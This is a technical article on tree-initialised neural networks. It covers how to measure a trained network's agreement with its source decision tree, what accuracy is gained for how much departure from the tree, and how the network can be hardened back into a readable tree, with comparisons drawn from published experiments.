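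| Task | Tree's accuracy | Trained network's accuracy | Agreement before training | Possible agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 85.1% | 90.1% | 88.2% | 75.2% to 95.0% |
| Banknote | 96.5% | 99.96% | 62.2% | 96.4% to 96.5% |
| Breast Cancer | 92.9% | 96.9% | 54.0% | 89.8% to 96.1% |
| Digits | 65.7% | 97.2% | 72.6% | 62.9% to 68.5% |
| Spambase | 90.2% | 93.7% | 78.0% | 83.9% to 96.5% |
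| Wine | 89.9% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 86.5% to 93.2% |

On four of the six tasks, unrestricted training must have raised the network's agreement with the tree, because both models were mostly right. On Digits, agreement must have fallen, because the tree misclassifies a third of the images and the network learned to classify most of those correctly. On Banknote, a stopping rule based on raw agreement would have had little effect once the network became accurate, however far its splits had drifted.

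Regression has a similar limit. Root-mean-square differences behave like distances, so the gap between the network's and the tree's predictions cannot be smaller than the difference between their errors or larger than their sum. On Concrete, the tree's error was 8.80 megapascals and the trained network's was 5.54, so the gap is between 3.26 and 14.34 megapascals. If the network's predictions were perfect, the gap would equal the tree's error.

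### Checking for shared mistakes

Checking whether the network and the tree err on the same examples can reduce the influence of accuracy on measured agreement. Error consistency, which Klein and colleagues study, does this by applying Cohen's kappa to whether each model is right or wrong on each example, rather than to the classes they predict.

The two versions of kappa, error consistency and kappa on predictions, can give opposite impressions. Klein and colleagues prove that error consistency is 0 if exactly one of the models is perfect. For a perfect network on the mushroom data, error consistency would therefore be 0, while kappa on predictions was 0.967.

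In a less extreme comparison, Craven and Shavlik's extracted trees agreed with the networks on 94.1% of cases in a heart-disease dataset and 85.7% in a DNA-promoter dataset. If both are treated as two-class tasks, models with the reported accuracies but unrelated mistakes would have agreed on 71.9% and 80.5% of cases. Error consistency is therefore 0.79 for heart disease but only 0.27 for promoters, where the models agreed mostly because both were right.

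Differences in accuracy between the tree and the network still limit error consistency. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) gives its maximum for an accuracy gap of d as (1 − d)²/(1 + d²), which is 0.80 for a gap of ten percentage points. That figure is correct for accuracies of 45% and 55%, but the maximum for 85% and 95% is 0.46. A low score also doesn't mean the conversion failed, since training is supposed to correct the tree's mistakes.

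### The same answer by another path

Suppose an applicant aged 24 with no existing loan has a balance of 9,000. The bank credit tree predicts a refusal because the balance is below 10,354.5. If training lowers that threshold to 8,000, the applicant passes the balance test but fails the age test, which requires an age above 26.5. The prediction is still a refusal, so this case counts as agreement under every measure above. But an explanation read from the reference tree would wrongly give the low balance as the reason.

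Detecting such changes requires comparing the structure of the two models. Mérida and colleagues call this challenging, especially for models from different families, because they may have no common representation. The comparison is easier for a tree-initialised network, since each split unit and leaf unit starts out as a known part of the tree. The comparison becomes harder to interpret if training also changes the path connections.

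### Measures of structure from published work

*Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues, 2025) reviews several ways to measure the distance between two trees. Some compare the leaves that inputs reach. Others compare the features the trees test, so they miss any change in the thresholds. Measures that also compare the positions of the splits can give a nonzero distance between two trees that apply the same tests in a different order.

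*Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) avoids both problems by describing each path as a set of feature ranges and a prediction. For numerical features, the distance between two paths adds up the shifts in the lower and upper ends of each range, divided by twice the feature's full range. It also includes a penalty λ if the predicted classes differ. To compare whole trees, the method matches their paths so that the total distance is as small as possible.

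In the three-leaf example, suppose both features run from 0 to 1 and training moves the root's threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. This shifts one end of the x₁ range by 0.1 on each of the three paths, which adds 0.05 per path and 0.15 in total. Bertsimas and Digalakis divide the total by 2ᴰ(2D + λ), an upper bound for trees of depth D. With D = 2 and λ = 4, the bound is 32, so the distance is about 0.5%.

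These percentages look small even when the trees are very different. When Bertsimas and Digalakis changed thresholds by 50% on average, the distance averaged 12.5%. The measure also treats a shift through an empty part of a feature's range the same as one through a dense cluster of inputs. And it works only with axis-aligned splits, because an oblique split doesn't give each feature its own range.

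### Measures that suit a converted network

Simpler measures are possible because the units of a converted network start with known roles. None of the studies of tree-initialised networks discussed so far reports the measures below, so how well they work in practice is unknown.

**Leaf agreement** is the share of inputs for which the network's most active leaf unit represents the leaf that the input reaches in the tree. If the splits are hard and the leaf predictions have not changed, the network and the tree also make the same prediction whenever they agree on the leaf. Prediction agreement minus leaf agreement is then the share of inputs for which the network gives the tree's prediction through a different leaf. With 95% prediction agreement and 80% leaf agreement, this happens for 15% of inputs.

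With soft splits, the average weight on the correct leaf is also useful. In the earlier soft-split credit tree example, the applicant with a balance of 10,000 had a weight of 0.59 on the leaf for refusal due to low balance. This is the correct leaf and has the largest weight, but 41% of the weight is on other leaves.

**Threshold movement.** For a split that still tests one feature, the new threshold is the negative of the bias divided by the weight. Dividing the shift from the tree's threshold by the feature's range makes splits comparable. A second measure counts the inputs that reach the split in the tree but that the network's split sends the other way. A shift of 10% of the range may reroute no applicants, and a much smaller one may reroute a fifth of them. This measure also works for oblique splits.

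**Weight on the original feature.** This is the original feature's share of the total weight in a split, where each weight is counted as its absolute value times the standard deviation of its feature. Without this scaling, changing a feature's units would change the share. When the root of the three-leaf tree became "0.8x₁ + 0.5x₂ > 0.6", the share of x₁, the original feature, was 0.8/1.3, or 62%, assuming both features vary equally. If x₁ had a standard deviation of 0.3 and x₂ had one of 0.1, the share would be 0.24/0.29, or 83%.

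**Number of features per split.** Counting non-zero weights is pointless after unrestricted training, because almost all weights will have moved slightly. It is more useful to count only features with at least 5% of the scaled weight, for example. But many small weights can matter together. If the original feature has a scaled weight of 0.8 and 29 others have 0.02 each, the 29 all fall below the cut-off but make up 42% of the total. Their effects will largely cancel out if the features are independent, but could change the split considerably if they are strongly correlated. The share of rerouted inputs shows which is the case.

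Each of these measures has a blind spot, so it makes sense to use several.

| Measure | Published use | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same leaf | Pairs of trees, in the review by Sondag and colleagues | A changed prediction in the leaf |
| Distance between paths | Pairs of trees, by Bertsimas and Digalakis | How many inputs a shift affects |
| Rerouted inputs at each split | None found | Changes that affect only unusual inputs |
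| Weight on the original feature | None found | Correlation between features |
| Features per split | None found for networks | Many small weights acting together |

### Where to measure

Agreement should be measured on data that were not used to fit the tree, train the network or decide when to stop training. Both models learned from the same training outcomes, so their predictions may match more often on those examples than on new ones. Comparing the models does not require the true outcomes, so new data are easier to get for this purpose than for measuring accuracy. For example, a bank could use recent loan applications before it knows who repaid.

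Agreement estimates from small samples are unreliable. To estimate the uncertainty, Klein and colleagues draw cases at random with replacement until they have a new sample of the original size, recalculate kappa, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the kappa values form a confidence interval. In their simulations of error consistency, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases. The Wine validation sets had only about 36 cases each, and agreement there had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across runs.

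Agreement is worth reporting separately for inputs near a threshold. Suppose 5% of applicants are close to one, and the network disagrees with the tree on half of them but agrees on everyone else. Overall agreement is 97.5%, but the tree correctly predicts the network's decision only half the time for borderline applicants, who may be the most likely to ask for an explanation.

Measuring agreement at each leaf helps show where the tree and network disagree. To choose which part of an extracted tree to expand next, Craven and Shavlik multiply the share of inputs that reach a node by the share of those inputs on which the tree and network disagree. Adding up this product over all the leaves of a reference tree gives the overall disagreement. A leaf with 60% of inputs and 95% agreement contributes three percentage points, while one with 2% of inputs and 50% agreement contributes only one, even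 though the second leaf is the more serious problem for anyone who ends up in it.

Some leaves may contain too few real cases to judge agreement. Craven and Shavlik's method generates extra inputs by drawing each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, within the limits set by the path to the leaf. This can fill a rare leaf, but because it ignores correlations between features, it may produce implausible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. Results on generated inputs are best kept separate from results on real ones.

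### How much agreement is enough

A figure such as 93% is hard to judge without a baseline. A useful one is how much the tree itself would change if refitted on slightly different data. Turney's *Bias and the Quantification of Stability* defines the stability of a learning algorithm this way, as the agreement between the models it produces from two samples of the same population.

Trees fitted to different amounts of the same data can differ greatly. Bertsimas and Digalakis fitted one tree to half of a training set of sarcoma patients and another to all of it. The first had a depth of 4 and used five features, while the second had a depth of 2 and used two. By their measure, the distance between the trees was 11.2%. Two trees chosen for stability had a distance of 0.18%, differing only in one threshold, by about 7% of the feature's range.

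For a converted network, the comparison could work as follows:

1. Set aside test data.
2. Draw 100 new training sets from the original one, with replacement.
3. Fit a tree to each, using the same settings as for the reference tree.
4. Measure how often each new tree agrees with the reference tree on the test data.
5. Compare the network's agreement with this range.

If the refitted trees agree with the reference tree on 90% to 94% of inputs, a network that agrees on 93% differs from it no more than a refitted tree might. Each new training set contains only about 63% of the distinct original examples, so this baseline probably overstates how much a tree would change with a fresh sample of full size. The same comparison works for the path distance, but not for measures that rely on matching units, because a refitted tree doesn't have a counterpart for each original split.

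Mérida and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They point out that a network may depart from one tree without departing from every tree that the data could produce, so they repeat their experiments with 30 different trees. But they don't report how much those trees agree with one another.

Another useful comparison is with an ordinary network trained from random weights to about the same accuracy. If it agrees with the reference tree as often as the converted network does, the converted network's agreement probably comes from it and the tree both being right, and has little to do with the conversion.

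The right standard also depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a general description of the data may accept any network that differs from the reference tree no more than refitted trees do. A bank that uses the reference tree to explain individual refusals needs the network to give the same answer as the tree, for the same reason, every time. Otherwise some of the bank's explanations will be wrong, even if refitted trees differ from the reference tree just as much.

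## How much accuracy is gained for how much departure from the tree

A network that must match its reference tree on 95% of inputs can be at most five percentage points more accurate than the tree. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because the tree is right on some of the inputs where the two disagree.

### Accuracy and agreement at 36 slopes

Mérida Montes de Oca and colleagues (2020) and Mérida and colleagues (2022) measured accuracy and agreement together while varying the softness of the network. They wanted to help analysts find out whether a dataset needs smooth decision boundaries, before choosing a type of model.

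The 2022 experiments covered eight classification datasets, one of them simulated. For each dataset, the researchers chose the depth of the tree by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model on one part of the data and checks it on the rest. They then divided the data at random 30 times, each time using half for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing. For each division, they fitted a tree and built 36 networks from it, with split slopes between 1 and 9,000, which made 1,080 networks per dataset. They trained each network for up to 100 passes, stopping early if 10 passes brought no improvement on the validation set.

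The table shows the results at the slope with the highest average accuracy. The p-values come from Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which checks whether the paired differences between tree and network centre on zero.

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Best slope | Tree's accuracy | Network's accuracy | Kappa | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1,000 | 3 | 3 | 90.6% | 98.9% | 0.821 | < 0.001 |
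| Wine | 178 | 13 | 8,000 | 96.2% | 95.6% | 0.976 | 0.08 |
| Votes | 435 | 16 | 50 | 97.7% | 97.1% | 0.974 | 0.49 |
| Vehicles | 94 | 18 | 60 | 87.1% | 86.5% | 0.982 | 0.22 |
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 23 | 4 | 98.3% | 100.0% | 0.967 | < 0.001 |
| Student maths | 395 | 31 | 5 | 73.5% | 72.1% | 0.601 | 0.02 |
| Spam | 4,601 | 58 | 1 | 91.6% | 94.1% | 0.845 | < 0.001 |
| Lesions | 152 | 371 | 8,000 | 89.1% | 88.9% | 0.892 | 0.15 |

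Training improved accuracy on three datasets, and the best slope was low on all three. On four others, the best network was about as accurate as the tree and rarely made a different prediction. On student maths, the best network was slightly less accurate than the tree, although it departed further from the tree than on any other dataset. The slopes are hard to compare between datasets because the researchers did not rescale the features. They warn that preprocessing can greatly change the shape of the curves.

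### What the curves look like

On the simulated data, each class comes from a normal distribution, so the best boundary is smooth and a tree can only approximate it with steps. At steep slopes, the network is about as accurate as its tree. As the slope falls, the network's accuracy rises steadily to a peak at a slope of 3, while its agreement with the tree declines.

Nearly all of the network's departure from the tree, measured by a kappa of 0.82, consists of corrections. With two equally common classes, this kappa means that the network and the tree disagree on about 9% of cases. Each disagreement is either a correction or a new error, and accuracy rose by 8.3 percentage points, so the network corrected about 8.6% of cases and made new errors on about 0.3%, or roughly 22 corrections and one new error in a test set of 250. No network with the same accuracy could have had a kappa above about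 0.83.

The lesions data, from colonoscopies, show the opposite pattern, with accuracy and agreement both falling as the slope decreases. The best slope is close to the top of the range. At a slope of 8,000, the splits are practically hard and receive almost no gradient, so training can change little apart from the output weights. Networks with lower slopes were free to learn more but did worse. Mérida and colleagues conclude that rigid rules are enough to describe this dataset. A more cautious reading is that this kind of training found nothing better with only 76 training examples and 371 features.

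On the spam data, accuracy and agreement rise and fall together. Mérida and colleagues attribute this to the tree already being fairly accurate, so that a more accurate network agrees with it more often. Both measures are flat for slopes from 9,000 down to 700, drop between 600 and 90, and recover below 90. Accuracy is highest at a slope of 1, the softest setting tested. The researchers suggest that small changes to the tree's structure hurt accuracy, and that only a soft network is flexible enough to make up for them.

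Kappa is slightly higher on spam than on the simulated data, but the network gains less accuracy for its departures from the tree. Assuming the two classes are equally common, the network and the tree classify nearly 8% of messages differently. The network corrects about 5% and makes new errors on about 2.5%, or roughly 60 and 30 messages in a test set of 1,150. Kappa doesn't distinguish corrections from new errors, so it is worth counting them separately.

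Because the spam curve dips in the middle, someone who tried only slopes from 9,000 down to 100 would see accuracy fall and might conclude that softening does not help.

### Why lesions gave such different results in 2020 and 2022

The 2020 study found a kappa of 0.448 on lesions, half the later value. Its networks were also much less accurate than its trees.

| Lesions | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
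| Best split slope | 700 | 8,000 |
| Leaf slope at that setting | 0.6 | About 3,500 |
| Tree's accuracy | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Network's accuracy | 80.7% | 88.9% |
| Kappa | 0.448 | 0.892 |

Mérida Montes de Oca and colleagues blame the soft leaf units that their double-logarithm formula produces. With a leaf slope of 0.6, the 15 wrong leaves of a full depth-4 tree together slightly outweigh the correct one, even if the splits are perfectly hard, so the network can disagree with its tree before training. The 2022 formula gives the correct leaf a weight of 1 and all the others 0.

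This explanation is plausible, but no experiment changed only the leaf slope. The later study also used 371 features instead of 699, allowed steeper slopes, and stopped training after 10 passes without improvement instead of 20. The descriptions of the output layer differ too. The formula printed in 2020 sets each output weight to the share of training examples in the leaf, which contains no information about their class. If the researchers built the networks that way, the networks had to learn every leaf's class from scratch during training.

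The new formula did not increase agreement everywhere. On student maths, kappa fell from 0.851 to 0.601 as the best slope moved from 200 to 5, but the network's accuracy was almost the same, at 72.5% and 72.1%. Here too, other settings had changed. When several slopes give similar accuracy, choosing by accuracy alone can select a network that departs far from its tree without being more accurate.

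### How reliable the differences are

Both studies chose the best slope by its average accuracy on the test sets and then reported that same accuracy. The highest of 36 averages tends to be somewhat too high because it is partly luck. On spam, the effect must be small, since the average is uncertain by only about 0.1 points and the gain is 2.5 points. On lesions, luck could matter more because each test set has only 38 cases, but the bias favours the network, which still did not beat the tree.

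The 30 divisions also reuse the same examples, so their results are not independent and the p-values are too small. Wang and colleagues correct for this in their own tests by increasing the standard error. For 30 divisions with a test set half the size of the training set, the same correction makes the standard error four times as large. When it is applied to the published averages and standard deviations, the gains on the simulated, mushroom and spam data remain significant, but the loss on student maths does not.

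Mérida and colleagues also trained ordinary networks, choosing the best of 36 small designs by cross-validation. These were significantly less accurate than the converted networks on seven of the eight datasets. Some of the gaps are suspiciously large. On wine, for example, the ordinary network scored 62.7% and the converted one 95.6%. *Feature Learning for Interpretable, Performant Decision Trees* reports 98.9% on the three-class version of the wine data for an ordinary network with standardised features. The poor results are probably due to unscaled features and very small layers, and so are weak evidence about the value of starting from a tree.

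### Accuracy when nothing limits the departure

TreePIN² is at the far end of this trade-off because it trains every weight for 50 passes without constraining the network to stay close to the tree. Wang and colleagues compared it with the source tree, the He and Xavier random initialisations, and two other methods that initialise a network from a tree. These were STBI, from Lutz and colleagues, and DJINN, a 2019 method that uses the dependencies between a tree's splits to lay out and initialise the network.

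The first six rows show macro-F1 in percent (higher is better), and the others show root mean squared error (lower is better). All figures are averages over 20 divisions of the data.

| Task | Tree | TreePIN² | He | Xavier | STBI | DJINN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 63.9 | 72.6 | 71.6 | 71.9 | 71.4 | 71.2 |
| Banknote | 96.4 | 99.96 | 99.96 | 99.96 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Breast Cancer | 92.5 | 96.7 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 96.5 |
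| Digits | 64.7 | 97.2 | 95.7 | 96.4 | 89.6 | 89.0 |
| Spambase | 89.6 | 93.4 | 92.7 | 93.1 | 93.6 | 93.4 |
| Wine | 89.9 | 96.8 | 73.3 | 81.4 | 75.4 | 43.0 |
| California | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Diabetes | 64.2 | 65.4 | 56.0 | 55.1 | 55.3 | 53.8 |
| Airfoil | 4.35 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 2.69 | 2.85 | 4.27 |
| Concrete | 8.80 | 5.54 | 6.15 | 5.99 | 6.31 | 8.37 |
| Protein | 5.20 | 4.03 | 4.09 | 4.12 | 4.21 | 4.66 |
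| Gas | 1.29 | 1.15 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.17 | 1.23 |

TreePIN² beat its tree on every task except Diabetes. It was also ahead on Diabetes at first, averaging an error of 59.9 over the first ten passes, but then got worse. A network of the same design with random starting weights had a lower final error than TreePIN² in all 20 divisions. With fewer than 300 training examples, the faster start seems to have led to faster overfitting.

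None of the final differences from He or Xavier initialization was statistically significant, not even TreePIN²'s lead of more than 23 points over He on Wine. TreePIN² scored higher in all 20 divisions of the data, but the He results varied widely and the researchers corrected for 180 comparisons. A more important problem is that Wine has so few examples that each pass through the data makes only one weight update. The He networks were probably still improving after 50 updates, so their low score mostly reflects the short training.

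TreePIN² did significantly better than STBI on four tasks and than DJINN on six. This does not show that it is better than either method as originally published, because Wang and colleagues adapted both to a single tree, fixed their layer sizes and training time, and dropped their usual searches for good settings.

Comparing TreePIN² with networks of the same design but random starting weights gives the clearest evidence of what the tree contributes. On Digits, the randomly started networks finished within 0.02 points of TreePIN², even though the tree scored more than 30 points lower. The tree's thresholds and paths sped up early training there but made no visible difference to the final score. On Airfoil, Concrete and Protein, however, TreePIN² kept a significant advantage over these networks.

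That score on Digits required a large departure from the tree. With accuracies of 65.7% and 97.2%, the tree and the trained network must disagree on at least 31% of images, or about 113 of the 360 in the validation set. If the network had agreed with the tree on 95% of images, its accuracy could not have exceeded 70.7%, which is 5 points above the tree's.

### Choosing a point on the curve

The curves of Mérida and colleagues suggest a way to choose how far a network may depart from its tree. With a few changes, the procedure could look like this:

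1. Set a minimum agreement before training anything. If the tree has to explain individual decisions, the minimum should apply to leaf agreement as well as to predictions.
2. Set aside test data. Use separate validation data to decide when to stop training and which slope to use.
3. Train networks at several slopes on several random divisions of the remaining data. Mérida and colleagues found that the curves moved in one direction within each power of ten, so a few slopes per power of ten may be enough.
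4. Plot accuracy and agreement against the slope, with the tree's accuracy as a reference line.
5. Among the slopes that meet the minimum, pick the most accurate on the validation data. If several are about equally accurate, pick the one with the highest agreement. If none clearly beats the tree, keep the tree.
6. Measure accuracy and agreement once on the test data, and look at the cases where the predictions changed.

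Suppose a bank's tree is right on 84% of validation cases and the bank requires 95% agreement. Training at four slopes gives these invented results:

| Slope | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84.1% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 86.5% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 89.0% | 90.0% |

The bank would choose a slope of 10 and give up 2.5 points of accuracy to stay above its minimum. If the figures are the same on the test data, the network changes 90 of the tree's 2,000 decisions. To gain 2.5 points over the tree, it must correct 70 of the tree's errors and make 20 new ones.

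Those 90 applications are worth reading individually. The 20 new errors may have something in common, such as coming from a group of applicants with few training examples. If most of the 70 corrections come from one leaf, splitting that leaf might achieve much of the gain without a network.

The horizontal axis could show the number of training passes, the strength of a penalty, or the set of weights that may change, instead of the slope. Using the number of passes would take the least computation, because a single training run produces the whole curve if agreement is recorded after each pass. Wang and colleagues recorded performance after every pass but not agreement.

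### Would a better tree do as well?

These experiments usually fit the reference tree with a greedy algorithm, often with a depth limit. Some of the network's advantage may therefore come from a poorly fitted tree, and a better tree could close the gap while keeping every split readable.

*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of this question, compared CART with optimal trees on 109 two-class datasets. Optimal trees have the highest possible training accuracy for a given size. With the same depth limit, they were on average more accurate than CART on new data, by 1.3 percentage points at depth 3, 1.6 at depth 4 and 1.7 at depth 5. CART without a depth limit slightly outperformed the optimal trees of depth 5, but its trees were five times as large.

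More data does not fix a greedy tree that has a depth limit. When van der Linden and colleagues generated data from a tree of depth 3, CART with that depth limit never got above about 98% accuracy, because extra examples did not change its early splits. The optimal method reached 100% with eight leaves, the same number as the true tree.

Another option is to train a tree by gradient descent, as GradTree does. In experiments by Marton and colleagues, GradTree had the best macro-F1 on 13 of 22 two-class datasets and CART on six. On datasets with more than two classes, CART was best on eight of 14 and GradTree on five.

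Four of these datasets also appear in the TreePIN² experiments, which allows a rough comparison of macro-F1 scores.

| Dataset | TreePIN²'s source tree | CART in the GradTree study | GradTree | TreePIN² network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 96.4 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 99.96 |
| Wine | 89.9 | 90.7 | 93.3 | 96.8 |
| Spambase | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.3 | 93.4 |
| Bank | 63.9 | 60.8 | 64.0 | 72.6 |

The better of the two alternative trees closes about two thirds of the gap on Banknote and half on Wine and Spambase, but almost none on Bank. These shares are approximate because the studies prepared and divided the data differently. On the mushroom data, CART scored 99.9 and GradTree 100.0 in the same experiments. Mérida and colleagues' gain of 1.7 points there may therefore be possible without a network, although the different encoding of the categories could also have helped those trees.

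In the GradTree study, Marton and colleagues found that optimal trees did worse than CART on most two-class datasets, and they write that such trees often overfit. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute such findings, including those of the GradTree study, to a failure to tune the size of the optimal trees. With tuning, they found optimal trees less prone to overfitting than greedy ones. The optimal trees in the GradTree study were also at a disadvantage because they were limited to a depth of 4 and only five bins for each numerical feature.

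Fitting the tree better helps less if the true boundary is diagonal. On artificial data with a straight diagonal boundary, van der Linden and colleagues found that CART without a depth limit was more accurate than the small optimal trees. But as the data grew, CART added many more leaves for little extra accuracy.

For such data, a small oblique tree may be a better choice. Good and colleagues trained oblique trees with a penalty that keeps the number of features per split low. The table compares these trees, after hardening, with CART and an ordinary network.

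| Dataset | CART (splits) | Oblique tree (splits) | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 90.4% (8.5) | 98.3% (2.0) | 98.9% |
| Breast cancer | 93.5% (13.0) | 97.2% (1.3) | 97.5% |
| Sonar | 73.5% (14.1) | 79.9% (3.9) | 87.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 96.4% (320) | 97.6% (240) | 99.4% |

On wine and breast cancer, trees with one or two oblique splits are almost as accurate as the network, but these splits no longer test a single feature. On sonar and handwritten digits, the trees are still less accurate than the network, and those for handwritten digits are far too large to read.

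These results support trying a better tree before converting one into a network, especially when the original tree has a tight depth limit. In tests by van der Linden and colleagues, fitting an optimal tree of depth 4 usually took seconds or minutes, but it took more than two hours with 300 yes-or-no features and 100,000 examples.

A more accurate tree still has to disagree with the original on every input it corrects. This disagreement matters if the original is an approved set of rules that people already use, but not if the new tree can replace it, since the new tree explains its own predictions.

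A better tree also lacks the other benefits of conversion, such as joint training with other components, but someone who needs those can convert the better tree instead of the original. None of these experiments converted an optimal or gradient-trained tree, so it remains unknown how much accuracy further training would add to such a tree.

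## Turning the trained network back into a readable tree

A bank that has trained a network from its tree may still want a tree at the end, because staff can follow a tree's decisions themselves. The method for converting the network back depends on which weights training changed.

| What training changed | How to recover a tree | What the tree looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf values and thresholds | Read them off the weights | Same layout as the reference tree |
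| Feature weights in the splits as well | Harden the splits | Oblique, or axis-aligned if each split keeps one feature |
| Path connections as well | Fit a surrogate tree or convert the network exactly | Usually a new layout |

### Reading the tree off the weights

If a split unit has a nonzero weight on only one feature, its threshold is the negative of the bias divided by the weight. The two branches swap if training has made the weight negative. For example, −0.4x + 0.2 > 0 means x < 0.5. If the network was trained on standardised features, a threshold t becomes μ + s·t in the original units, where μ is the feature's mean and s is its standard deviation.

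When the one leaf unit that fires outputs +1 and the others output −1, the value of leaf l is 2wₗ + b − S, where wₗ is its output weight, b is the output bias and S is the sum of all the output weights. If training changes the output weights of the three-leaf example from 5, 20 and 10 to 6, 19 and 10, and the bias from 35 to 36, the sum is still 35 and the new leaf values are 13, 39 and 21. Doubling the weights alone would give 12, 38 and 20 and miss the change in the bias.

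Hehn and Hamprecht note in *End-to-end Learning of Deterministic Decision Trees* that the same mapping works for forests as long as training preserves each tree's structure.

If the feature weights have changed, the simplest option is to keep them all and test whether the weighted sum exceeds zero, which gives an oblique tree. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) produce an axis-aligned tree instead. They keep only the largest weight in each split, divide the threshold by it, and make each leaf return its most probable action. Their printed formula uses the largest weight rather than the largest absolute weight, so with weights of −3 and 0.2 it would keep the wrong feature.

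Dropping a feature can also move the split a long way. For example, dropping x₂ from 0.8x₁ + 0.5x₂ > 0.6 gives x₁ > 0.75, which treats x₂ as always 0. If x₂ averages 0.5, a better replacement is 0.8x₁ + 0.25 > 0.6, or x₁ > 0.44. The input (0.6, 0.5) passes the original split and x₁ > 0.44 but fails x₁ > 0.75. With standardised features every mean is 0, so this correction is unnecessary.

If training has changed the path connections, a reader can no longer tell from the weights which leaf belongs to which combination of answers. Resetting the connections to their original values would produce a tree but lose part of what the network learned.

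### Why a hard tree can predict something else

Suppose a soft root sends 0.55 of an input left, to a leaf with a probability of 0.4, and 0.45 right, to a leaf with a probability of 0.9. The network predicts 0.55 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.625. The hard tree sends the whole input left and predicts 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.5, the predicted class changes even though the weights are unchanged.

Hardening changes the prediction by the share of the input on the branch not taken times the difference between the leaves, here 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225. It therefore barely changes the prediction where the splits are already sharp or neighbouring leaves agree. If the slope in the example were ten times as steep, the left branch would get 0.88 of the input and the network would predict 0.46, which is already on the same side of the cut-off as the hard tree's prediction.

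Depth makes the problem worse. If five splits in a row each send 60% of an input's weight to the larger side, the leaf at the end has only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the weight in the network's prediction. The hard tree bases its whole prediction on that leaf.

That leaf may not be the one with the most weight. If the left branch in the example split again into nearly equal halves, the hard tree would still go left, even though each leaf there would have a weight of about 0.28 and the leaf on the right would have 0.45.

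### Measured losses

Silva and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train soft trees on four control tasks, then hardened them. They did the same with rule lists, which are trees where one branch of every split leads straight to a leaf. The table shows average rewards, where higher is better.

| Task | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Soft rule list | Hardened rule list | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
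| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 414.4 | 500 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 97.9 | −88 | 84.5 | −78.4 | 87.7 |
| Tracking wildfires with drones | −32.0 | −36.4 | −32.3 | −39.8 | −86.7 |
| Fighting in a StarCraft II mini-game | 6.6 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 0.7 | 6.6 |

The hardened tree lost almost no performance on the pole task, and on wildfires it still did much better than the network. On the spacecraft task, it lost far more than the difference between the soft tree and the network. Silva and colleagues describe the hardened trees as competitive with the best network on the first two tasks, but this is true only of the pole task. Because they removed the extra features and the softness at the same time, the results do not show which change caused the losses.

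Marton repeated this kind of hardening on five control tasks and averaged the results over five training runs per task. The last column gives results for trees of depth 8 that Marton fitted to imitate the ordinary network.

| Task | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Ordinary network | Imitation tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 128 | 500 | 476 |
| Acrobot | −77 | −205 | −72 | −75 |
| LunarLander | −124 | −221 | 241 | −150 |
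| MountainCar | −4 | −10 | 95 | 96 |
| Pendulum | −310 | −1,343 | −191 | −854 |

Marton calls this gap between the trained and the final model "information loss." It also appeared in five tasks set in small grid worlds. The soft trees scored between 0.84 and 0.97, and hardening reduced the score to between 0.26 and 0.66 on four of the five tasks. Across tasks, the drop was about three standard deviations.

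Silva and colleagues lost half a point on CartPole, the same pole-balancing task. They hardened the best agents from a search over tree sizes. Marton chose the training settings by the soft tree's reward, without checking how well the tree would perform after hardening. This may explain part of the difference, so it may be better to choose settings by the hardened tree's performance.

Control tasks may also exaggerate the loss compared with ordinary prediction. One wrong action changes the situation for the next decision, so a few changed predictions can ruin a whole run.

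Softness alone can also lower a hardened tree's accuracy in ordinary prediction. In Moayyedi and Yang's annealing experiment, the hardened trees kept all their feature weights, but those trained at a fixed slope of 1 still lost 7 percentage points of accuracy.

### Reducing the loss

Raising the slopes during training makes the network behave like a hard tree before it is hardened. In Moayyedi and Yang's experiment, this almost eliminated the loss from hardening. Hehn and Hamprecht start with a slope of 1 and add 0.1 after each pass through the data. They train for 20 to 65 passes, so their slopes end between about 3 and 7.5. These slopes are gentle for standardised data, but their oblique splits can also become sharper as the weights grow.

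Regularisation deals with the other source of loss, the features that an axis-aligned tree has to drop. If a penalty on absolute weights, like TreeGrad's, has already shrunk the weights of unimportant features, removing those features changes little. But Silva and colleagues point out that even a split with few non-zero weights remains soft, so an axis-aligned tree needs both remedies.

The third remedy is to refit the leaf values after hardening. During soft training in Hehn and Hamprecht's method, each leaf's class probabilities are averages over all training examples, weighted by how likely the leaf is to account for each one. Once the splits are hard, each example reaches only one leaf, so the old averages no longer match the examples each leaf receives.

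Hehn and Hamprecht show what the new value should be. With infinitely steep slopes, the log-likelihood of the training data is

Σₗ Σₖ Nₗₖ log πₗₖ,

where Nₗₖ is the number of examples of class k that reach leaf l, and πₗₖ is the probability the leaf gives to that class. The best choice is πₗₖ = Nₗₖ/Nₗ, the class's share of the examples in the leaf, as in an ordinary classification tree. For regression, it is the average outcome, as in CART.

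In the example above, suppose 200 training examples go left at the hard root and 110 of them are positive. Refitting changes the left leaf from 0.4 to 0.55, which restores the predicted class. Refitting takes one pass through the data and can't worsen the fit to the training examples. Leaves with few examples may still get unreliable values, and a leaf with none needs to be merged with its neighbour.

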